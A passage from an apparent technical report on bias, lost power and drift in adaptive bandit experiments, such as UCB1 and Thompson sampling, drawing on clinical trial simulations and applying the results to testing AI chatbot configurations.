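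When all three are present, the net bias can be positive or negative. The algorithm lil'UCB, which searches for the best arm, samples promising arms more, stops once one arm has far more observations than the rest combined, and reports that arm. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's average is too high in expectation, whatever the arms are like. They leave open whether the same is true of other best-arm algorithms.

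The records of rejected options are also biased. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) gives the example of a company that tests several prototypes of an online service and accepts each one whose average revenue crosses a threshold during the test. Averaged over all outcomes, a prototype's measured revenue is too high, but among the prototypes the company discards it is too low, because those never had a streak lucky enough to cross the threshold. A developer's log of rejected configurations will therefore make them look worse than they were.

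These theorems cover the reward and quantities that rise or fall with it, so they don't directly give the bias in a harm rate that the developer records separately. Suppose the reward is either a thumbs-up or nothing, and harms affect the allocation only through it. The bias in the recorded harm rate then equals the bias in the reward rate times the difference in harm rates between responses (liked minus the rest). In the two-draw example, if 2 percent of liked responses and none of the others do harm, the true harm rate is 1 percent but the expected recorded rate is 0.75 percent. If instead 2 percent of disliked responses and none of the liked ones do harm, the expected recorded rate is 1.25 percent. Adaptive sampling therefore tends to understate harms from responses that users like, such as flattery that encourages a bad decision, and to overstate harms from responses they dislike.

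### The size of the bias

Tiny examples exaggerate the bias, so a bias of 12.5 points after two requests is a poor guide to the bias in a test with a million. Until recently, mathematicians had proved more about the sign of the bias than about its size. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) gives formulas for its size for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1.

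UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus to each arm's average and sends the next request to the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of requests so far and n is the number that went to that arm. Suppose that after 100 requests, one arm has succeeded on 70 percent of its 80 requests and another on 60 percent of its 20. Their totals are 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 and 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28, so the second arm gets the next request despite its lower average. Unlike Thompson sampling, UCB1 uses no randomness when it chooses an arm from the data so far.

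The natural yardstick for a bias is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in an average, which is σ/√n if σ is the standard deviation of a single reward. If m arms tie for best, the formula of Wang and colleagues puts the bias of each, as a fraction of its standard error, at approximately

2(1 − 1/m)σ / √(2 ln T)

after T requests. With three tied arms, a σ of about 1 and 1,000 requests, that is 36 percent of the standard error. More data reduces the fraction extremely slowly, because T enters only through the square root of its logarithm. To halve it, the experiment would need a trillion requests.

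How much this bias matters depends on what the developer wants to know. For outcomes that are either success or failure, σ is at most 0.5, so the fraction is at most 18 percent. With three tied arms, the bias is then about half a percentage point after 1,000 requests and about a hundredth of a point after a million. Biases this small would not matter to someone choosing a chatbot. But the bias still affects statistical tests as the number of requests grows, because the threshold for significance shrinks along with the standard error. Wang and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards, three tied arms and 1,000 requests, a test of whether an arm falls below a given standard will raise a false alarm 6.8 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. A test of whether the arm exceeds the standard becomes too strict by a similar amount, and in a two-sided test the two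 errors roughly cancel.

For a given large number of observations n, an arm that is clearly worse than the best has far less bias than an arm tied for best. Its bias falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, while a tied arm's falls only a little faster than 1/√n. But UCB1 gives the worse arm very few observations, so within one experiment its bias remains a similar fraction of its standard error. For example, after a million requests, UCB1 will have sent about 700 to an arm 20 points behind the leader. That arm's bias is about 0.4 points and its standard error nearly 2 points, so the main difficulty is the shortage of data. If there is a single best arm, the formula gives it a far smaller bias than the others, small enough to ignore.

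Ties are therefore the difficult case, and near-ties are probably common among AI configurations. A new configuration is often the old one with an edited system prompt or a different setting. The quantised copies in Together AI's example are meant to behave like the original at lower cost. Developers also drop clearly inferior candidates before any user sees them, so the remaining ones perform similarly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms behave as if tied when the gap between them is much smaller than √(2 ln T)/√T. That threshold is about 12 percentage points after 1,000 requests and half a point after a million. Two prompts that succeed 60 and 61 percent of the time would effectively be tied after 1,000 requests, but not after a million.

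Their formulas do not cover Thompson sampling, which handles ties worse. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that when two arms are equally good, the share of traffic that a common bandit algorithm gives each of them does not settle on a predictable value. One run may end with nearly all the traffic on A and the next with nearly all of it on B. The difference between the two averages then does not follow a normal distribution, however much data accumulates in each round. The usual 95 percent confidence interval assumes that distribution, so it misses the true difference too often. Exact ties are rare in practice, but the same problem occurs when the arms are merely close.

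### Reweighting the results

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias of the plain average. In the version that *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) describes, the analyst gives each of the T requests a value equal to the outcome divided by the allocation probability if the arm received the request, and zero otherwise. The estimate is the average of these T values.

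The divisor matters because an ordinary average divides by the number of requests the arm happened to get, which depends on chance, whereas T is fixed. On each request, the arm has probability e of getting it and contributes 1/e times the outcome if it does, so its expected contribution equals the expected outcome, whatever happened on earlier requests.

The two-draw example shows this if the rule is changed so that the experimenter still sends a second request with probability 0.1 after a failure. Two successes give an estimate of 1, and a success followed by a failure gives 0.5, as before. Runs that begin with a failure give 0, except for the 2.5 percent of all runs in which a second request is sent and succeeds. That success is weighted by 1/0.1 = 10, so the estimate is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.025 × 5 = 0.5, so the estimate is no longer biased.

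The drawback of the weighted estimate is that it occasionally gives a success rate of 500 percent. Its typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is 0.83. The plain average under the same rule has a typical error of 0.43, even with its bias included. An analyst with only one run would usually be closer to the truth with the plain average.

A refinement called augmented weighting fills in a guess for the requests that the arm did not get and uses the weights only to correct the guess. The estimate is still unbiased if the guess is poor, as long as the guess is based only on earlier data. In the example, a guess of 0.5 lowers the highest possible estimate from 5 to 2.75 and reduces the variance by about 40 percent, although the estimate can now also be −2.25.

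These absurdities disappear with more data, but the standard confidence interval can still be unreliable. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) simulates an experiment with two identical arms. It splits the first half of the observations evenly, then gives 90 percent of the second half to whichever arm is ahead. The plain average is biased downward, as expected. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on whether the arm happens to win the first half. An arm that wins gets more data, so its estimate is tighter than a losing arm's. The standard interval assumes that estimates are normally distributed, but this mixture of tight and loose estimates is not normal, even after a million observations.

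Their remedy adds a second set of weights, which give less influence to results collected when the arm's probability was low. In the simplest version, these weights are proportional to the square root of the probability. A result from a period when the arm had 18 percent of traffic then counts 2.4 times instead of 5.6, and one from a period when it had 0.1 percent counts 32 times instead of 1,000. The estimate again has a small bias, but the bias disappears as data accumulate, and the confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should.

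In simulations with three arms and up to 100,000 observations, these intervals covered the true value about as often as they should, even when the worst arm had received only about 50 observations. The plainly weighted estimate, though unbiased, did very poorly. The ordinary average often had the smallest error, particularly when the arms differed a lot. When they differed little, however, the usual interval around it covered the true value much too rarely. The best method therefore depends on whether the developer wants an accurate single estimate or a reliable interval.

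Adaptive weights also require that the analyst know every allocation probability, and that none of these probabilities be zero or shrink as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of observations so far. An algorithm that collects as much reward as possible drops weak arms too quickly to meet this last condition, so the developer has to make it explore more. The theory also assumes that each arm's outcome distribution stays the same throughout the experiment.

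Zhang and colleagues relax that last assumption by working in batches. The algorithm updates its probabilities only between batches, so each batch is an ordinary randomised experiment with a fixed split. The analyst computes the difference between the arms in each batch, divides it by its standard error and combines the results. If every arm becomes more successful at weekends by the same amount, the weekend batch still gives a fair comparison. The combined result requires only that the difference between the arms stays constant, and if that changes too, the method can still give an interval for each batch.

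Batching doesn't add information, however, and an uneven split still increases the variance, as in Proschan and Evans's example of 20 patients. With 5 percent of a batch on one arm, the variance is about five times that of an even split. The method works only if each batch contains a reasonable number of observations from both arms. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of assignment to each arm, which they call clipping, although this puts more users on the worse arm. In one set of their simulations, the minimum was 5 percent.

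### Why nothing can reweight an empty arm

In the original two-draw rule, the probability of a second request after a failure is zero, so no choice of weights can correct the bias. Every request made had probability 1, so every weight is 1 and the expected estimate is still 0.375. The missing 0.125 would come from second requests that follow a failure. If their probability were 0.1, a few would occur and could be weighted to represent the rest, but at zero there are none to weight.

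This rules out UCB1, which always sends the next request to a single arm, so at each step every other arm has a probability of zero. It also rules out any plan that tests the arms equally for a while and then commits to the leader. Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) offer an alternative for such cases in *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*. To check whether an arm's true mean could be, say, 60 percent, they simulate the whole experiment many times on that assumption, with the same algorithm, and see whether the observed average would be unusual. The values that pass this check form the confidence interval. The simulation also needs means for the other arms, and Cho and colleagues set these slightly above the estimated values, because using the estimates themselves can make the check reject true values too often. In their tests, the intervals were up to 50 percent narrower than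 those of existing methods.

Even this approach assumes that the algorithm would keep returning to every arm if the experiment ran long enough. It corrects for an unusual pattern of sampling, but it can't estimate how an arm would have performed after it was abandoned. In the two-draw example, the experimenter could get an unbiased estimate from the first request alone, because every run includes it. A burn-in serves the same purpose in a real test, but it measures only how the configuration behaved during that period. If a developer closes an arm on Monday and users start asking for different things on Thursday, no calculation can recover the arm's failure rate on Thursday's requests.

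### What accuracy costs in reward

All these repairs work better if the algorithm keeps sampling arms that look bad, but bandit algorithms are designed to avoid this. They minimise regret, which is the reward lost by not using the best arm every time. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) show in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* that minimising regret necessarily reduces the power to estimate differences between arms. They look for Pareto optimal designs, where neither regret nor accuracy can be improved without worsening the other.

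Estimating a worse arm's average more precisely means giving up more reward. Sending n requests to an arm that is worse by Δ loses nΔ in expected reward. The standard error of that arm's average is at least σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reward, so halving the error takes four times as many requests and loses four times as much reward. Suppose the worse of two configurations succeeds about half the time, 2 percentage points less often than the better one. Measuring its success rate with a standard error of 1 point takes about 2,500 requests and loses about 50 successes. A standard error of half a point takes about 10,000 requests and loses about 200.

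At its lowest, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of requests, but data on the losing arm then remain sparse however long the test runs. At the other extreme, *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025), which studies participants who affect one another's outcomes, finds that regret grows in proportion to the number of participants when estimates are as precise as those of a conventional experiment. Wang and colleagues find a related trade-off for bias within the UCB family, where quadrupling regret halves the ratio of bias to standard error.

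A company choosing the colour of a button gains little from a more precise estimate of how the losing colour performs. In a safety test, the developer may need to know how the losing configuration fails, perhaps because it is the fallback if the winner has to be withdrawn. Losing fifty successes to learn this is a minor harm if a failure means an unhelpful answer, but a serious one if it means an injury.

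Another reason to explore more, unrelated to estimation, is that average regret conceals rare runs with very high regret. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that when rewards vary continuously, the probability of a regret greater than x is roughly 1/x over a wide range for algorithms that achieve the lowest possible average regret, including Thompson sampling. A regret a thousand times larger is therefore only about a thousand times less likely, whereas with a normal distribution it would be practically impossible.

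The bad runs typically occur when the best arm performs poorly at first by chance, and the algorithm then samples it too rarely to correct the underestimate. A short streak of bad luck is enough, since the number of poor results required grows only with the logarithm of the length of the experiment. The opposite mistake, in which a worse arm looks best by chance, is far less likely to last, because the algorithm keeps sampling that arm and its luck would have to hold over most of the experiment.

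Fan and Glynn prove that in these runs the averages of the inferior arms are accurate. The configuration that receives nearly all the traffic will have a large and accurate record, but checking that record will not show that the test abandoned a better configuration in the first hour.

The probability of a regret above x declines somewhat faster than 1/x if the reward is simply success or failure, though it approaches 1/x again as the arms become more alike. More exploration makes bad runs rarer. For UCB-type algorithms, doubling it changes the probability from roughly 1/x to roughly 1/x², so a regret above 1,000 becomes something like a one-in-a-million event instead of one in a thousand. Average regret rises by about the same factor as exploration, which is a fairly small sacrifice for this protection if a company will run the test only once.

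### Where deployment breaks the assumptions

Most of these theorems assume that each arm's outcomes are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Drift violates this assumption, but simple inverse-probability weighting still estimates the average an arm would have achieved over everyone in the experiment. Adaptive weighting doesn't guarantee this, because it gives some periods more influence than others. The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* extends its designs to a baseline that changes arbitrarily, provided that each arm's effect remains stable.

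Independence also fails for more ordinary reasons. A frustrated user may send the same question six times and produce six failures, and an algorithm that counts requests will treat them as six separate pieces of evidence. Fan and Glynn show that when successive rewards are positively correlated, an algorithm tuned for independent rewards can lose far more, on average, than predicted in theory. Assigning users instead of requests removes much of the problem but leaves fewer independent observations.

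Weighting also needs the true allocation probabilities, which may differ from those in the configuration file. If a server is overloaded and the router diverts long requests to another arm without logging the change, those requests had a different probability from the one in the log. An engineer can raise an arm's share from 5 to 20 percent after looking at the results without harm, as long as the system still assigns at random and records the new share. But ending the test because the results look good brings back the stopping bias, which the weights do not correct. Always-valid methods, which allow for repeated looks at the data, deal with the resulting false alarms but give wider intervals.

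The confidence intervals of Hadad and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues rely on the normal approximation, which requires enough observations for the average to follow roughly a bell curve. About 50 were enough in the simulations by Hadad and colleagues, where the outcomes varied continuously. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests, 50 observations will almost always contain no failures. The estimated rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the confidence interval runs from zero to zero.

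## Simulation studies of wrong allocation, lost power and drift

To simulate a trial, a statistician sets the true success rate of each arm, has a computer generate the patients' outcomes, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the statistician knows which arm is better, they can count how often the trial gets it wrong. Critics and defenders of adaptive allocation both cite such studies. They disagree more about which allocation rules and trials the results apply to than about the results themselves.

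### How often the worse arm gets more patients

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated a two-arm trial of at most 200 patients, 10,000 times for each design. The trial stopped early if the probability that one arm was better passed 99 percent. When both arms succeeded a quarter of the time, Thompson sampling put over 20 more patients on arm A than on arm B in 43 percent of the simulations. It favored B by that margin equally often, so about 86 percent of these trials had an imbalance of more than 20 patients, though no patient was worse off for it. Robertson and colleagues repeat the 43 percent as the highest chance found of Thompson sampling putting over 20 more patients on the inferior arm, but neither arm was inferior in these simulations.

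When B's true success rate was 35 percent and A's was 25 percent, the chance of an imbalance that large in A's favour was 14 percent. With B at 45 percent, it was 5 percent. In the 35 percent case, B received 66 more patients than A on average, but in the worst 2.5 percent of trials A received at least 164 more than B.

The cause is usually early bad luck, as in the bad runs Fan and Glynn describe. Suppose the first ten patients split evenly, and B, the better arm, fails with all five of its patients while A succeeds with two of its five. With the uniform prior from the chatbot example, the probability that B is better is 1 in 11, so Thompson sampling gives B about 9 percent of the next patients. If the true success rates are 35 percent for B and 25 percent for A, a start at least this bad for B happens about 4 percent of the time.

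Robertson and colleagues ran their own simulations to see whether other rules had the same problem. They used success rates of 25 and 35 percent, removed early stopping, and counted a trial as badly allocated if the worse arm received more patients than the better arm by over a tenth of the trial's total.

| Allocation rule | Badly allocated, 200 patients | Badly allocated, 654 patients | Average successes, 200 patients | Average successes, 654 patients |
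|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in every block | 0% | 0% | 60 | 196 |
| A coin toss for each patient | 6.9% | 0.5% | 60 | 196 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.7% | 4.2% | 65 | 220 |
| Thompson sampling, tempered | 3.8% | 1.0% | 63 | 210 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 1.1% | 0.0% | 61 | 199 |
| Biased coin aimed at a target ratio | 0.3% | 0.0% | 61 | 199 |
| Everyone on the better arm | 0% | 0% | 70 | 229 |

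When a coin toss assigns patients, chance alone gives the worse arm over 20 more patients than the better arm in 7 percent of trials, compared with 14 percent under Thompson sampling. The imbalance can also be much larger under Thompson sampling. In the worst 2.5 percent of coin-toss trials, the worse arm received at least 28 extra patients, a split of about 114 to 86. The corresponding figure for Thompson sampling was 182, a split of 191 to 9.

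Thompson sampling's record of bad allocation doesn't apply to all adaptive rules. Several almost never allocate badly, mostly because they adapt very little. The urn and the biased coin gave the better arm only 14 to 17 extra patients out of 200. They gained about one success, compared with five for Thompson sampling and ten with perfect knowledge. A developer who chooses a bandit to serve users better during the test can't get most of that benefit while keeping the risk of bad allocation as low as the urn's.

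The tempered version is a reasonable compromise. If p is the probability that an arm is better, it gives that arm a share of

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c).

With c = 1 this is Thompson sampling, and with c = 0 it is an even split. At c = 1/2, a treatment with a 90 percent probability of being better receives 75 percent of the patients. The version in the table raises c gradually from 0 to 1/2 over the trial, so early chance results barely affect the allocation. A burn-in of 20 evenly randomised patients also helped in simulations by Thall and colleagues, but it lowered Thompson sampling's 14 percent only to 8 percent.

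The size of the difference between the arms matters as much as the rule. With 200 patients and a success rate above about 40 percent on the better arm, every adaptive rule that Robertson and colleagues tested was less likely to allocate badly than assigning patients by coin toss. They add that the risk is greatest when the arms have similar success rates, which is also when a patient loses least by getting the worse one.

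For a given difference, more participants also reduce the risk, as the 654-patient column shows. The risk depends roughly on the size of the difference relative to the random error in the averages, which shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If the gap is 1 percentage point instead of 10, it therefore takes about a hundred times as many participants to keep the risk the same. The risk is 14 percent at 200 patients, so it would also be 14 percent at about 20,000 requests for two configurations that differ by 1 point, and at about two million for two that differ by a tenth of a point.

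### When uneven arms lose power

The extra variance of a lopsided split usually reduces power. In simulations by Thall and colleagues with success rates of 25 and 45 percent, Thompson sampling correctly picked the better arm in 59 percent of trials, compared with 86 percent for an even split with the same stopping rule. Thompson sampling put fewer patients on the worse arm, an average of 24 against 41 for the even split. Setting c to 1/2 raised the rate of correct picks to 80 percent with only 28 patients on the worse arm, so full-strength Thompson sampling seems a poor choice.

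None of these designs would satisfy a regulator, because checking for a winner after every patient gave them all type I error rates between 18 and 25 percent, including the one with the even split. An even split with checks only after 50, 100, 150 and 200 patients kept the rate at 5 percent and still had 86 percent power. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2015), by the same three statisticians, concluded that fixed odds with scheduled opportunities to stop are preferable for confirmatory trials. *Worth Adapting?* (Lee, Chen and Yin, 2012) also found that equal randomisation generally needs fewer patients for the same error rates.

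An uneven split can be more powerful than an even one, however. A success rate near 50 percent is harder to measure than one near 0 or 100, because the outcomes vary more. For a fixed total number of participants, Neyman allocation maximises power by giving each arm a share proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the arm's success rate. With success rates of 25 and 35 percent, the better arm gets 52 percent of the participants, and the gain in power over an even split is negligible.

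Neyman allocation brings a larger gain in precision for an AI product that usually works, but it is also harder to justify ethically. If two configurations succeed on 95 and 99 percent of requests, it sends 69 percent of the traffic to the one that fails five times as often, and lowers the variance of the comparison by about 12 percent. Robertson and colleagues point out that the most powerful split assigns more participants to the worse arm whenever the two success rates total more than 100 percent. Likewise, if a harm occurs in 1 percent of conversations with one configuration and 5 percent with the other, the most informative experiment exposes most users to the more harmful configuration.

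The biased coin in the table has a different target allocation, with each arm's share proportional to √p, where p is its success rate. This minimises expected failures for a given power and always favours the better arm. In simulations cited by Robertson and colleagues, it was at least as powerful as equal randomisation and led to fewer failures. With success rates of 25 and 35 percent, the better arm gets 54 percent of patients. With rates of 95 and 99 percent it gets 50.5 percent, so in a mature product with rates this high, the rule hardly differs from an evenly split A/B test.

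In a trial with several arms, power can mean the chance of detecting any difference between arms or the chance of detecting that one particular arm beats the control. An allocation rule may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Donald Berry has argued that adaptive randomization is most useful in trials with many arms (Wathen, 2017). In three-arm simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, a biased-coin rule raised the chance of detecting any difference by 2 to 4 percentage points.

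### Thompson sampling in three university courses

*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) is the closest of these studies to software practice. It began with real students in three university courses, using Thompson sampling to choose among explanations, hints and other messages in their online homework. Students rated how helpful each message was, and the ratings served as the reward. The instructors liked that this could benefit current students, and they could watch the allocation probabilities on a dashboard.

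By the end of one experiment, the algorithm was giving 77 percent of students an explanation by analogy and 23 percent a quantitative one. The two explanations had average ratings of 0.75 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.80). Part of the imbalance came from a decision to count each rating ten times, which made the algorithm favor one explanation sooner. In another experiment, 60 students got a worked solution, six got a hint and two got only the answer. The worked solution had the highest ratings, but with so few students in the other arms, the difference between its ratings and those of the answer alone was not significant.

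Williams and colleagues then simulated 5,000 experiments with 785 participants each. When participants are split evenly, that sample size gives about 80 percent power to distinguish success rates of 45 and 55 percent. To measure the type I error rate, they set both rates to 50 percent.

| Allocation and analysis | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, standard test | 5.0% | 81.2% |
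| Thompson sampling, standard test | 13.4% | 56.2% |
| Thompson sampling, inverse-probability weighting | 11.0% | 35.9% |
| Thompson sampling, threshold set by simulation | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| 90% to the current leader, 10% split evenly | 6.3% | 39.2% |

Thompson sampling thus made both kinds of error more common. The weighting largely removed the bias in each arm's average, as theory predicts, but it did little to reduce false alarms and lowered power considerably. The fourth row shows the standard test with a stricter threshold for declaring a difference. In simulations of Thompson sampling on identical arms, the difference between arms had to exceed about 2.6 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to keep the false alarm rate near 5 percent.

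This modest change in the threshold reduces power from 56 to 17 percent because Thompson sampling assigns fewer participants to B as the evidence against it grows, which makes strong evidence hard to collect. When B trails by 1.96 standard errors, it has about a 2.5 percent probability of being better, so it receives about 2.5 percent of new participants. At 2.6 standard errors, its share is about half a percent, or roughly four people in an experiment of 785.

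When the two arms were identical, the algorithm still ended up giving one of them at least 90 percent of participants in 33 percent of the simulations. When there was a true 10-point difference, this happened in 87 percent. An allocation probability of 95 percent on a dashboard is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference than an instructor or product manager would naturally assume.

### Two identical configurations and a better second week

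All these results assume that success rates stay constant. A longer version of the weekday and weekend example shows the size and direction of the false difference that drift can create. Two identical configurations, A and B, each succeed on 60 percent of requests in one week and 80 percent in the next. The experiment splits the first 1,000 requests evenly and then gives A 90 percent of the next 1,000.

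| | Week one | Week two | Both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 720 of 900 (80%) | 1,020 of 1,400 (72.9%) |
| B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 380 of 600 (63.3%) |

A and B have the same success rate within each week, but A leads by 9.5 points over the two weeks combined. A standard test would put the probability of so large a gap between identical arms at well under 1 in 10,000. The false difference equals the change in the success rate multiplied by the difference between the arms' shares of requests in the second week. A received 64.3 percent of its requests that week and B received 16.7 percent, a difference of 47.6 percentage points, which turns a 20-point rise into a 9.5-point lead. If the success rate falls from 80 to 60 percent instead, the same split gives A 67.1 percent and B 76.7 percent, and A looks worse by the same amount.

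Luck alone could easily produce that second-week split. After each arm has received 500 requests, Thompson sampling gives A 90 percent of traffic if A is ahead by about 4 percentage points. Identical arms produce a lead of that size, in either direction, about one time in five.

A lucky leader tends to keep its lead when conditions improve and lose it when they worsen. After a rise, an algorithm that pools both weeks calculates that A is almost certainly better and sends B about 2 requests in 100,000, so it collects almost no evidence that B has improved too. After a fall, B appears to be ahead because most of its data come from the good week. The algorithm then moves traffic to B, whose average drops in turn.

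Comparing the arms within each week or using inverse-probability weighting avoids the error, but both methods require knowing when the allocation shares changed. A dashboard that divides successes by requests since launch gives the wrong success rates.

### Which rules drift affects

When Thall and colleagues let the success rates of two identical arms rise together by 20 percentage points over the trial, the type I error rate of Thompson sampling doubled from 18 to 36 percent. With an even split and a check after every patient, it rose only from 24 to 25 percent. Much of the excess error without drift therefore came from checking after every patient, while the increase under drift came from the changing assignment odds. The error rate also rose with an even split and four scheduled looks, from 5 to 8 percent, possibly because the stopping thresholds suited a success rate of 25 percent and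 drift pushed the success rate well above that.

In *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017) removed early stopping to isolate the effect of drift. Their main simulations had 100 patients, identical arms and a success rate that started at 30 percent and rose by up to 24 points. They compared rules with different aims, including a tempered form of Thompson sampling and a rule that aimed at the √p target. Another rule, based on the Gittins index, comes from the exact solution to the classic bandit problem and accounts for the information each assignment could provide for later patients.

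Drift raised the type I error rate of the two rules that favour patients most. With patients randomised in groups of ten, the rate rose from 5 to almost 25 percent under the Gittins rule as drift increased, and from 9 to almost 15 percent under tempered Thompson sampling. It stayed just above 5 percent under the √p rule, because that rule's target is an even split when the arms are identical, and its allocation always stays close to the target. Drift did not affect the error rate under equal randomisation.

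Villar and colleagues conclude that drift is a serious concern only if it changes the outcome probability by more than about 25 percent. They seem to mean a relative change, since the error rates were already substantial when the success rate rose by 8 percentage points from 30 percent. Drift of that size may not be unusual. *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs* (2019) cites a 1987 study that found that moderate time trends were common in a sample of large American cancer trials. It proposes holding the allocation odds constant within each block of patients, much like the batches of Zhang and colleagues.

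### Adjusting for what has changed

If the analyst knows what is drifting, a statistical model can include it. In one scenario, Villar and colleagues simulated three-arm trials of 200 patients in which those with a certain biomarker had a 60 percent chance of success and the rest had a 30 percent chance. The share of patients with the biomarker rose from 50 to 95 percent during the trial. Under the Gittins rule, the type I error rate was about 17 percent when the model ignored the biomarker and about 6 percent when it was included. The equivalent in AI testing would be to record each request's language or type of task and compare results among requests of the same kind.

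Adjusting the odds of each treatment to a patient's characteristics works only if those characteristics are recorded correctly. Thall and colleagues describe a real trial of two chemotherapy regimes for sarcoma, in which the odds depended on each patient's tumour type and previous radiotherapy. Clinics often entered these incorrectly. For one group of patients, the final data on the trial's website implied a 96 percent chance of getting the two-drug combination, while the correct data implied 52 percent. The mistakes did no damage only because the combination happened to be better in every group.

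A randomisation test needs no model of the drift. The analyst keeps the outcomes in their original order and assumes that every patient would have had the same outcome on either arm. The analyst then reruns the allocation rule on those outcomes many times with fresh random draws, and records the difference between the arms each time. If the real difference is larger than all but 5 percent of the simulated ones, it counts as significant. Any good or bad period is present in every rerun, so it cannot by itself make the real result look unusual.

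The randomisation test kept the type I error rate under the Gittins rule between 4.4 and 4.8 percent, however strong the drift. The simulated threshold in the classroom study doesn't protect against drift, because it assumes a constant success rate of 50 percent. But the randomisation test has less power than an adjusted standard test. In trials of 150 patients with success rates of 30 and 70 percent and no drift, Villar and colleagues found that, under the Gittins rule, the randomisation test had 61 percent power and the adjusted test 81 percent. Splitting patients evenly gave 99 percent power. The Gittins rule put 87 percent of patients on the better arm, which produced about 22 more successes per trial than an even split.

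The randomisation test suits AI experiments in one respect, because a company can easily rerun its own allocation code. To do so, it must have kept the exact version of that code and the order in which results arrived. The test also requires code that randomises. UCB1 would make the same choices in every rerun, apart from ties, so there would be no alternative allocations to compare with the original.

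### Protecting the control arm

In trials with several new treatments, Villar and colleagues prefer to change the design. They modified the Gittins rule so that the control arm always gets at least an equal share of patients, which is a third in a three-arm trial. Under drift, the modified rule's type I error rate did not differ noticeably from that of equal randomisation, even with a standard test.

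Protecting the control also gave more power. In another set of 200-patient trials with the changing biomarker, one of the two new treatments was better than the control. Equal randomisation detected this 70 percent of the time, the unmodified Gittins rule 37 percent and the protected version 77 percent. They averaged 117, 135 and 126 successes respectively, so protecting the control kept about half of the benefit to patients and more than made up the lost power. A developer could apply the same idea by giving the current configuration a fixed share of traffic and letting a bandit divide the rest.

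In a large experiment, though, a protected control does not fully solve the problem of drift. Suppose the control keeps a third of the traffic in both weeks of the earlier example, while one new configuration goes from a third to 60 percent. The new configuration then has 64 percent of its requests in the better week and the control has 50 percent, which creates a false difference of 2.9 points. That would be about a quarter of a standard error in a trial of 100 patients, too small to notice, but it is nearly four standard errors with 10,000 requests a week. The simulations support the protected control for trials of the size they studied, but an AI developer still needs to compare the arms within each period.

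### Controls from an earlier period

Platform trials keep a control arm open for years while new treatments join and leave. When a treatment joins late, its concurrent controls are the patients assigned to the control arm from then on, and its non-concurrent controls are those assigned to it earlier. Using non-concurrent controls saves money and means fewer patients are needed, but any drift between the two periods becomes part of the apparent treatment effect. An AI developer who compares this week's candidate with last month's logs of the old configuration is using non-concurrent controls, even if neither configuration was part of a bandit.

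*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that relies on a third arm to use the earlier data. Suppose the old configuration succeeds 60 percent of the time in week one and 80 percent in week two, while configuration A rises from 65 to 85 percent. Configuration B joins in week two and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so it is no better than the old one. But if the old configuration has equal traffic in both weeks, its pooled rate is 70 percent, which makes B appear 10 points better.

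The model uses A to measure the drift. A rose by 20 points, so the old configuration's 60 percent in week one corresponds to 80 percent in week two. The model then averages this adjusted figure with the one observed in week two, giving the adjusted figure a weight of

½ × (week-one controls / all controls)

when A and the control arm have the same numbers as each other in each week. With equal traffic in both weeks the weight is a quarter, and the variance of the estimated control rate falls by a quarter. However much earlier data there is, under this arrangement the variance can't fall by more than half.

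The method assumes equal drift in every arm. If A had risen by 30 points, perhaps because its users were learning how to phrase their requests, the model would adjust the old configuration's 60 percent to 90. The combined control rate would be 82.5 percent, and B would look 2.5 points worse than it is. Bofill Roig and colleagues show in simulations that unequal drift can inflate the type I error rate. Even drift that is equal in percentage points may not be enough, because the usual model for successes and failures works with odds. A rise from 60 to 80 percent multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, while a rise from 65 to 85 percent multiplies them by 3.1.

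They also explain how an experiment may create its own drift. In depression trials, patients' expectations affect how they rate their symptoms. If few patients get the placebo and promising new drugs join the platform, everyone may become more hopeful, and the placebo group may report more improvement than it did a year before.

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) covers Bayesian methods that give earlier controls less weight the more they differ from concurrent ones. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) mentions models with smooth time trends and considers trials with an interim analysis. The assumptions behind these methods are worth accepting when each control is a patient who must undergo two liver biopsies, as in one example that Bofill Roig and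 colleagues discuss. A chatbot company can usually get thousands of concurrent controls in an afternoon, so it has little reason to risk those assumptions being wrong.

### What more traffic fixes and what it makes worse

Lost power is much less of a problem at the scale of a popular AI product if the outcome is common. With a million requests and a success rate of about 60 percent, an even split has 80 percent power to detect a difference of 0.3 points. A 99 to 1 split has the same power to detect a difference of 1.4 points, which is probably enough to decide which configuration to keep. For rare harms, the smaller arm may still produce almost no cases.

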